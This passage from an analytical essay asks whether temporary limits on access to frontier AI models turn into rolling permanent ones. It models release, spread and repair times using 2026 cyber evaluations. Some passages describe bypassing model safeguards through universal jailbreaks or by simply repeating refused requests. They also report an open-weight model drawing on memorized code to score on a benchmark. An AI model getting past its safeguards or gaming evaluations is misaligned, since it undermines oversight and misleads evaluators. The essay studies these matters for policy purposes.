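# Do successive AI generations turn temporary limits on access into permanent ones?

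## What is the worry that temporary limits on AI access never end?

AI developers sometimes restrict who may use their most capable systems. A developer may keep a new model for its own staff, sell access only to customers whose identity it has checked, or give the model to selected organizations weeks or months before the public gets it. Governments can also restrict access through export controls and pre-release reviews. The usual reason is to prevent misuse. A model that helps engineers find and fix software flaws can also help criminals find flaws to exploit, and knowledge of dangerous viruses raises similar worries. Supporters often describe these limits as temporary and say everyone should get access once defenders have prepared.

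The treadmill problem is an objection to the promise that limits on access will be temporary. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given date, and that level keeps rising. If a stronger model arrives before people have finished preparing for the last one, the case for a limit applies again to the new model, and then to the one after that. Each limit may be temporary, but some limit would always be in place.

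### Who decides, and for how long

The dispute sharpened in 2026 over one model, Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April the American developer Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model but declined to release it, because it judged the model too skilled at cyberattack for broad release. Anthropic instead started Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology firms access so that they could prepare for the danger before less careful developers had an equivalent. This is a defender-first release, in which selected defenders get a new model for a time before the public does.

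Critics object that limiting access requires someone to choose who gets it. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington policy institute, warns that gated releases and export controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. Control over access also shifted quickly from companies to the White House. In June the White House put Mythos and its safeguarded public version, Fable 5, under export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both. By July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

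The worry doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, thinks the drift toward concentration comes from the incentives of a few organizations, not from any design. Others suspect bad motives, or at least mixed ones. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he believes many of the developers' safety views are sincere, but he points out that the same firms face cheaper rivals and have weak defenses against them.

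People who favor limits reply that limits gain time. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which keeps hospitals from filling up while researchers develop a vaccine. They concede three drawbacks: useful products reach people later, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims about its own model, and a divide opens between those who have the technology and those who lack it. They accept these drawbacks because, for now, AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws more than their repair.

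That reply holds only if the limits are in fact temporary. The Stimson Center essay accepts that a short restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but denies that the same answer can work every time. Ee and Kraprayoon expect managed access to become more relevant as AI advances in other fields, including biology. If they are right, there will be more occasions to limit access.

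### A flaw, a patch and the months between

Suppose a clinic books appointments through a program from a small software company, and the program has a flaw that would let an outsider read patients' records. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability, and a working method of using it an exploit. A researcher reports the flaw to the company in March, and in April the company issues a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. The clinic doesn't install the patch until September, because its one technician must first check that the new version still works with the laboratory's system, and because the booking desk can't close on a weekday. An attacker who learned of the flaw in May would have had four months to use it. After September, attackers can no longer use the flaw against this clinic, but they can still use it against other clinics that haven't installed the patch.

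The technician's caution is reasonable. Ee and Kraprayoon recall that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. The clinic is also a lucky case. Schneier (2026) notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that many systems cannot be patched and that many others never get the patches available to them.

A period like May to September, in which attackers can use a capability against which defenses are not yet in place, is an offense window. Whether AI widens such windows or narrows them depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much attackers gain compared with defenders from the same technology or the same spending. Three lengths of time matter as well:

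- The release interval, G, runs from one generation to the next. A generation here is a new frontier model materially more capable than the last in the field concerned, such as finding software flaws. A new version number with the same skills does not count.
- The spread time, L, runs from a capability's first appearance in a frontier model to the appearance of a comparable model that anyone can obtain.
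- The repair time, D, runs from defenders' first access to a capability until defenses against it are widely in place.

Access often spreads through open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall such a model. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* notes that a company selling access over the internet can still cut off a customer or change a safeguard, but loses most of these options once the parameters are public.

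### The argument in premises

With these terms, the treadmill problem comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each new generation gives attackers an ability against which defenses are not yet in place.
2. Defenses against that ability take longer to mature than the next generation takes to arrive. In symbols, D > G.
3. Each new advantage for attackers justifies a new limit, for the same reason that justified the last one.
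4. Therefore some limit is always in force, even if everyone sincerely intends each limit to end.

Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months and defenders need ten months to prepare for each. The limit on the first model lasts from month 0 to month 10, the limit on the second from month 4 to month 14, and the limit on the third from month 8 to month 18. On average, two and a half limits are in force at once, which is the ten months of preparation divided by the four months between generations. If defenders needed only three months, each limit would end a month before the next model appeared, and no limit would be in force for a quarter of the time.

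The short version of the objection tends to leave out spread time. If a comparable open-weight model appears in month 6, the limit on the first model stops keeping the capability from attackers four months before defenses are ready. Those four months, D − L, are an offense window. A government that wanted only to keep the capability from attackers would have little reason to continue the limit after month 6. A limit is therefore useful for the shorter of D and L, and useful limits follow one another without a gap only if both D and L are at least as long as G. If capabilities spread faster than new generations arrive, each limit would stop being useful before the next began, and the problem would be exposure to attack rather than permanent restriction.

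Each premise can fail. The first requires new generations to keep finding weaknesses that earlier ones missed, but some repairs are permanent. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and Schneier stresses that attackers can never use those again. In support of the second, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release decisions, argues that repair is slow because defenders must build and test a patch, while attackers need only exploit the flaw. The contrary view is that defensive AI improves just as fast, in which case D would shrink along with G.

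The third premise is a policy judgment with unstated assumptions. A danger justifies a limit only if the limit prevents more harm than it causes. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed for longer when they have to wait for the best tools. A limit on one company's model may also leave the same capability available elsewhere. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks against 68.6% for Mythos. A match by one rival does not make the skill available to everyone, so it does not measure L, but it does mean that a rule covering only Mythos no longer covered every model with that capability.

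The conclusion also depends on what would count as the end of a limit. Anthropic said that it would not make Mythos generally available until safeguards could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, as The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* reported. A developer could finish such safeguards while the clinic's booking program still had its flaw, or still be working on them after the clinic had installed every patch. The repair time D therefore does not determine how long such a limit lasts.

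### Toner's adaptation buffer

A year before Mythos, the policy researcher Helen Toner explained in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why she thought open-ended limits would fail and what short ones might be good for. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or cause an epidemic, that some people would try, and that society is not ready. But she rejects the inference that the only remedy is to keep such AI from spreading.

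Her reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Policy can therefore restrict access in two ways. A frontier restriction limits access to whatever model is newest, so it applies to a different model each generation. A fixed-capability restriction limits access to one stated level of capability, whichever model has it. Frontier restrictions stay manageable because few organizations can afford to train frontier models. Fixed-capability restrictions get harder to maintain every year, and misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that could help a novice black out a power grid remains just as dangerous after better models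 appear.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. She expects the same of indefinite AI nonproliferation, so she calls it both ineffective and damaging to freedom.

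Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had reached a similar view and gave figures for the falling cost of training. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The second figure is a vendor's claim, and both concern general performance rather than dangerous skills, so they are better evidence that costs are falling than of how fast they are falling for any particular hazard. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that limits on an absolute level of capability would eventually apply to ever smaller actors, perhaps private citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Limits on relative performance may stay feasible for longer.

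Instead of indefinite control, Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare between seeing that a dangerous capability is coming and its wide availability. She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide availability or by seeing the danger sooner. For delay, she favors limited and targeted efforts, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Earlier warning could come from trials that measure how much a model helps people with hazardous work. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for the risk of novices working with known pathogens.

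Much of the work to be done in that time has nothing to do with AI. Her examples include training for the operators of critical infrastructure, plans for recovery after a large cyberattack, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring of disease. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by the point at which they interrupt harm. If a hospital's power supply might be attacked, a government can make the attack harder or riskier to attempt, help the network withstand it, or make sure the hospital has a backup generator. The generator is equally useful whichever AI model the attacker used, and a society that relied on such measures would have less need to start over with each release.

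Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrived together within a few years, along with economic or geopolitical turmoil, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. The buffer might be too short even for a single threat if someone found a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators were too slow to change. Bernardi and colleagues also worry that rapid AI progress may create problems faster than institutions can carry out solutions, and note that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was well understood. They all concede that D may exceed L. Toner still prefers adaptation because she thinks effort spent on clamping down would do less good than the same effort spent on preparing.

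### The case for lasting nonproliferation

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as governments keep fissile material from them.

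They begin with a test for technologies that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Those that favor defenders should spread widely, and those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe should be limited. Whether to limit those that favor attackers but do only local harm is debatable. They put AI for engineering pathogens and AI for attacking infrastructure in the class to be limited. Cures take longer to develop than a new pathogen takes to spread. Infrastructure has "patch lag", in which software fixes are delayed, sometimes by years or decades, because a plant must run without interruption or because the firm that wrote its software has gone out of business. They exempt frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, so even on their account the balance between attackers and defenders varies by system.

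They propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft, and building safeguards into the models the public uses, with fuller access for researchers who can prove who they are and what they need. They also propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because no one can take back a file that thousands of people have copied.

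Toner calls this program "indefinite." Hendrycks and colleagues' test is conditional, so if defenders gained the advantage in some field, it would no longer justify restrictions there. But they give little reason to expect that in biology, and their comparison with fissile material suggests controls that last for generations.

The two sides differ most over computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing that goes into a model and its capabilities, and they infer that control of chips will hold rogue actors back. Toner can accept the correlation but reject the inference, because even if computing power predicts who will lead at a given date, last year's capability can still run on this year's cheaper hardware. On her view, chip controls can limit how many organizations build frontier models, but they cannot prevent someone from keeping eight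 chips in a basement. Her objection looks correct for any capability whose cost keeps falling. It has less force if the cost falls slowly, since delaying a hazardous biological capability by ten years would be very valuable even if the delay eventually ended.

### Two senses of "permanent"

People who say that limits on AI will become permanent may mean either of two things. One is that a particular capability stays restricted for good, so that the virologist model, for example, never reaches the public. The other is that every capability is eventually released but the newest is always restricted, so the public always remains some months behind a selected few.

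Toner argues against a lasting ban on one capability. Her argument does not apply to a rolling limit, and she comes close to endorsing one when she approves of keeping new models private for a while. The treadmill problem is the claim that a series of fixed-capability restrictions, each sincerely meant to end, adds up to a frontier restriction that nobody proposed. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date or condition unless someone renews it, would guard against a lasting ban more easily than a rolling limit, because a new rule can begin the day before the old one lapses.

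How much a rolling limit matters depends on what people need the newest model for. A clinic that wants help with its correspondence loses little by waiting ten months. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that economic rivals and defenders against attack need the best AI, not just good AI. He also argues that falling costs won't help them, because abilities at the level of Mythos may soon be cheap but its successor will cost more than Mythos did. If so, a fixed lag of a few months could keep the same firms and agencies ahead year after year, even if everyone else eventually got every capability they had. Critics fear that this would concentrate power.

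The two claims also call for different evidence. Testing the lasting ban means following a single capability to see whether anyone lifted the limit on it, or whether open-weight models made the limit pointless. Testing the rolling limit means comparing G with D and L, and checking whether each new restriction began before the previous one ended. If every restriction so far had ended, that would be strong evidence against the lasting ban but almost none against the rolling limit. The answers may also differ by field, since a patch can permanently fix a software flaw, while Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure.

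## How quickly do new models arrive, and how quickly do attackers get their equivalent?

Whether rolling limits on access ever end depends on how the repair time D compares with the release interval G and the spread time L. If D exceeds G, about D/G generations are under limits at once. If D exceeds L, attackers have the equivalent of each generation for a period of D − L before repairs are finished.

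### A worked example

Suppose a new generation arrives every 60 days and a comparable open-weight model follows each one 165 days later. Defenders get every model on its first day, and the developer lifts the limit on access when the defenders have finished preparing.

If a new model arrives every 60 days and attackers need 30 days to get its equivalent, the limit on the first model ends on day 30, and no limit is in force until the second model arrives on day 60. The public has the newest model half of the time.

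If defenders need 120 days, the limit on the first model runs to day 120, the limit on the second from day 60 to day 180, and the limit on the third from day 120 to day 240. From day 60 on, two generations are always under limits. Each limit still ends 45 days before the open-weight equivalent appears, so defenders are ready in time for every generation. In this simple case of the treadmill problem, the developer lifts every limit as promised, but the public never has the newest model.

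If defenders need 270 days, attackers have 105 days to use the first open-weight equivalent, which appears on day 165. The second generation's equivalent appears on day 225, when defenders still need 45 days to finish with the first. The third's appears on day 285, and defenders don't finish with the second until day 330. From day 165 on, attackers always have at least one capability that defenses don't yet cover.

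Each window of exposure lasts D − L days, so exposure becomes continuous once D reaches G + L, which is 225 days here. For repair times between 165 and 225 days, exposure is intermittent. With a repair time of 195 days, for instance, attackers would have an advantage for 30 days out of every 60.

| Repair time, if G = 60 and L = 165 days | Limits | Exposure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 days | Gaps between limits | None |
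| 60 to 165 days | Always at least one | None |
| 165 to 225 days | Always at least one, but each outlasts its usefulness | Windows with breaks between them |
| 225 days or more | Always at least one, but each outlasts its usefulness | Continuous |

If new models are released faster (G shrinks), more limits overlap, but no single offense window gets longer. If attackers get equivalent models sooner (L shrinks), every offense window gets longer, and keeping the original models private protects people less.

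### What the example takes for granted

The example requires defenders to finish every repair before a limit ends. A government could instead end a limit once hospitals, banks and browser makers were ready, without waiting for the slowest systems. If those sectors needed only 50 of the 120 days, there would again be gaps between limits, but the clinic that installed its patch in September could be attacked before then.

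The example also assumes that no repair carries over from one generation to the next. Suppose instead that three-quarters of the work done for the first generation, such as learning to test and install updates quickly, also protects against later ones. Defenders who needed 120 days for the first would then need only 30 for each later one, and there would again be periods with no limit on access.

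The example also assumes, too optimistically, that defenders can prepare for several generations at once. Suppose the same few engineers must finish one job before starting the next, and 120 days of work arrives every 60 days. The case that looked safe would then leave defenders exposed for longer with each release. They would finish preparing for the second generation on day 240, 15 days after its open-weight equivalent appears, and for the third on day 360, 75 days after its equivalent appears.

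### How often a new generation arrives

The best evidence for how often new models arrive is the release dates of models that evaluators found to be near the top in cyber skills. Most of the dates below come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The date for GPT-5.2 comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

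| Date | Closed models (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| June 2026 | – | GLM-5.2 |
| By the end of July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
| August 2026 | – | GLM-5.3 |

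Each of the two American companies released a new leading model about every two to three months in this period, so the example's 60 days is at the fast end of that range. Counting both companies hardly shortens the interval, because they tended to release at about the same time, in February and again in April.

The releases in the calendar count as new generations only if each brought a material gain in cyber skill, and the evidence for that is good but uneven. AISI ranks the two April models among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. GPT-5.6 then beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, according to the security trade publication SC Media. It also did best in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months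 ago*. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was smaller.

The pace can also be measured by how long a given improvement takes. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, noted that by September 2025 Claude's success rate on Cybench, a set of problems from security competitions, had doubled in six months. By early February 2026, its success rate on CyberGym, which uses flaws from real software, had doubled in four. If a new generation is defined by a doubled success rate, G is four to six months, about twice the time between releases.

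Neither number is firm. A success rate cannot pass 100%, so it cannot keep doubling, and a rise from 2% to 4% need not matter as much as a rise from 40% to 80%. Still, the difference between the numbers shows that G depends on how large a jump must be before someone thinks it worth restricting. Reacting to every new leading model would require a new decision every two or three months. Reacting only to jumps like the one in April 2026 would require fewer, but there have been too few such jumps to say how often they happen.

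### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Evaluators measure spread time by giving an open-weight model a set of tests, finding the closed model whose scores it matches, and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this in two ways.

It first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners and 8 experts. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

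The institute's other method uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for the model to find and exploit in sequence. A complete attack on one range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier.

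This is the source of the four-to-seven-month range. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute's unpublished tests had shown a lag of six to ten months, so its evidence suggests the lag has shrunk by roughly a third.

The evidence is limited to two open-weight models and eight expert tasks. The institute puts less weight on the ranges because there are few of them and because, when a model stalls, it is unclear whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges also had no active defenders. However, the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their scores may be a little low.

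The method also has a bias that more testing wouldn't remove, because it can only count capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. In July, no open-weight model the institute had tested came near the end of "The Last Ones", so the figure could not yet include the lag for that capability. The institute also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jumps of April.

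Other evaluators partly agree. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which again implies a lag of four months. Hacktron, a security company, roughly guessed the same lag after giving several models one long exploit-building exercise. Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 finished it, while GLM-5.2 and the open-weight Kimi 2.7 got about as far as Hacktron would have expected Opus 4.6 to get.

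The sources agree less about how cyber skill compares with general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older, so by its tests cyber skill spread faster than general ability. CAISI (2026) also put V4-Pro's overall ability about eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, instead reports a longer lag for cyber skills than for general ability. Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026.

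That cyber figure comes from Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On their index, which combines cyber test results into one score, GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. They published in mid-October, and as of late November the group's list had no newer lag estimate.

The four-month and six-to-seven-month figures come from different tests of different models, so they don't show that the lag has started growing again. It might plausibly grow, though, because GLM-5.2 had to match the models of February, whereas its successor had to catch up with a frontier that had just moved a long way in April. If the six to seven months are counted back from August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, they end early in 2026, before Mythos Preview.

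Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing in late September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports results that support this in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder test of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had never succeeded.

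On that evidence, L for the Mythos generation was a little under five months, from 7 April to the end of August. Anthropic has a motive to say that an unsafeguarded model from Z.ai, a competitor, has caught up, because the claim supports its case for caution about open weights. But it has little commercial reason to exaggerate how closely a cheaper model matches its own. The larger doubt is whether a tie on one benchmark makes two models comparable. Lee and Barry's index is broader, which makes it a useful check.

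Whichever figure is right, the equivalent came sooner than some people close to the subject expected. According to SC Media, Anthropic had said many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. After the release of GLM-5.2, Drew Dennison, the technology chief of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was building exploits and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". GLM-5.3 followed in August. Another executive's remark that today's frontier is open-weight "in a few weeks" gives too short a lag, since no evaluator cited here has found one under three months.

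### What these values imply for repair time

With a release interval (G) of two to three months and a spread time (L) of four to seven, the worked example gives rough thresholds for the time defenders need. If they need less than two or three months, there will be times with no limit in force. If they need more than that but less than four to seven months, some model is always under a limit, and no exposure results. Beyond four to seven months, each generation leaves an offense window, and beyond six to ten months (G + L), the windows join up. If the institute is right, the fall in L since 2025 has left defenders two or three months less for each generation.

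Suppose we use the slower measure of G, where a new generation means a doubling and takes six months, and open-weight models catch up in four. Then each limit stops being useful two months before the next generation arrives, and the worry is exposure to attack. The treadmill problem, in which useful limits never end, depends on the calendar version of G or something close to it.

### Two tests from October 2026

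A lag in months is an average over many tasks, but an attacker only needs a model that can do the tasks in a particular attack. In two tests from October, one open-weight model succeeded at one kind of attack, while other open-weight models failed at a related one.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users have it. The team tried to imitate a hacker with modest means who had only the information available when each version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3, working on its own, produced a web page that sent the attacker a file from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Each success cost about $1,000 in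 computing. The model had at most 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

Despite the low price, the team spent more than $100,000 in all on Firefox, including the work of building a realistic offline copy of the browser's surroundings. A hacker with modest means would not have had that budget or those researchers. Similar attacks on Chrome cost about as much and failed. Ament and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded, and they make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the team reported it, which should make such attacks harder.

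Closed models could do this kind of work earlier. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches. The success rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted patches, while Ament and colleagues counted browser versions, each with several fixes to choose from. But the order of the results is consistent with a lag of about five months between the two models.

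The patch gap also complicates the simple picture of D and L. Under a defender-first release, defenders use the frontier model to find an unknown flaw and then publish a repair, which shows attackers where to look. Exploiting the flaw with that hint may take a weaker model than finding it did. A program that gives defenders a head start can therefore create many brief offense windows while closing the long one. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep fixes private until they're ready to ship and get them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that still leaves attackers a few days to build an exploit, which can take them less than two days.

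Hacktron tested whether AI models could adapt an exploit for one of the critical flaws disclosed in October in PHP, a language that runs many websites. An exploit that works on one target rarely works on another without changes. Hacktron reported that frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours and the open-weight models failed, but that the gap would probably narrow. Closed models therefore still had a lead of unknown length on this task in the same weeks that GLM-5.3 was exploiting Firefox.

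### Why attackers may be earlier or later than the benchmarks

Attackers might get a capability long before an open-weight model has it. For someone who stole the parameters of a closed frontier model, L would be close to zero. Attackers can also pay for access to a closed model and try to talk it out of its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the nonprofit Far.ai had tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, and turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, which limits how long this route stays open.

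Safeguards on open-weight models offer much less protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic was testing its own product, but AISI also found an open-weight model's safeguards weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusal. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, which lengthened L by the same amount.

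Restricting a model may itself lengthen L by limiting distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment. If distillation is part of how open-weight developers catch up, a restricted model's capability should spread more slowly than that of a model on general sale, because imitators can't train on its outputs. Lags measured on models anyone could buy would then underestimate the lags for restricted models, which matter most here. The five months between Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, and GLM-5.3 are some evidence against a large effect.

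Benchmarks can also make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in public code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on code memorized in training, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes only to confirm a finding. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorization inflates scores on both sides. But a model released five months later may have trained on more of the test material, and memorization would not help an attacker facing a company's private code. In Irregular's separate test of staged attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model.

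The skill of the person using a model can matter more than the choice of model. Semgrep tested how well several models detect flaws that let one user see another's records, the kind of flaw the clinic's booking program had. SC Media reported that GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a plain instruction, on a scale that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, and the best result for Anthropic's coding tool was 37%. When Semgrep used its own software to direct the models to the right parts of the code, GPT-5.5 reached 61% and Opus 4.8 reached 53%. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one type of flaw, but the added software made more difference than the model in this test, so a capable criminal group with a five-month-old model might outdo an ordinary one with the newest.

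Lower prices also help attackers. A long run in the institute's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker can afford many failed attempts with a cheap model.

All of this concerns when an attacker could build an exploit, and harm comes later. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, points out that the Firefox attack would still require the attacker to set up a web page and get people to visit it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits his earlier claim that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that, more than a month after its release, little had visibly changed. Writing after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light in October, he largely stood by the claim but admitted he was nervous about it. A month is a short time to look for harm, particularly since victims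 often discover an intrusion late or never report it.

The spread time also varies by attacker. An intelligence service that can steal a model or break its safeguards may have the capability within weeks of the model's release. A small-time fraudster may have to wait for the open-weight version, and then some months more for somebody to package it into an easy-to-use tool. A 120-day limit could fail to stop the intelligence service but still give the clinic time to prepare for the fraudster.

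## If attackers and defenders get the same model, who gains?

Under the thresholds for the repair time D, each new model counts as a gain for attackers that defenders must then make up. But defenders can use the new model too, and if it speeds up their work as much as it does attacks, the treadmill problem may never arise. Several researchers have studied in theory which side gains more, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different things must happen after a defender finds a flaw.

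### Two searches through the same program

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether attacks get easier or harder when both sides invest more. In their model of software security, a program contains a fixed number of flaws, N, and each side searches for them at random. The attacker finds x and the defender finds y. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is x × (N − y)/N.

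Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the two sides always find equal numbers. If each finds 10, the defender will probably have found only one of the attacker's 10, which leaves 9 usable. If each finds 50, 25 are usable. If each finds 90, 9 are usable, and if each finds all 100, none are. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and compare it with building a wall along a border. An army can march through the gap in a half-built wall, so finishing the wall more than doubles its value.

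A better model lets both attackers and defenders find more flaws for the same effort, so its effect depends on how thoroughly people have already searched the program. If a program has 100 flaws, the two sides search independently, and defenders fix what they find, then a model that lets each side find 50 flaws instead of 10 nearly triples the number attackers can use, from 9 to 25 on average. A model that lets each side find 90 instead of 50 cuts that number by almost two-thirds, from 25 to 9. The same release could therefore hurt the users of an obscure booking program and help the users of a browser that security teams have searched for years.

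All of this assumes that the defender searches for flaws, a condition that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses. If the company behind the clinic's booking program never does, y stays at zero and the attacker can use every flaw it finds, up to all 100. Better models then help only the attacker, and there is no turning point.

In their simplest version, Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat the two searches as unrelated. They point out that automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would favor the defender. In the extreme case, both sides run the same model in the same way and find identical flaws, so the attacker finds nothing the defender missed. This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving everyone the same model at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't determine how strong it is, because they had no data on how much different tools' discoveries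 overlap. They judged the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, but were more confident that the balance would decisively favor defense in the long run if defenders ever find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones.

In their model, however, a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. The clinic's supplier learned of the flaw in March, but attackers could use it until September.

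### The race to a patch

Christoph Landolt and colleagues focus on that delay in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They model a game with weekly rounds and one to three flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and a failed attempt uses up that side's turn for the week.

Both sides must first find the flaw. The defender must then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker must build an exploit and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also try to find the flaw by working backward from the patch. The harm from each attack is proportional to the share of users who have not installed the patch.

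Before the game starts, the AI developer picks one of three policies for its new model:

- It can release the model to everyone at once.
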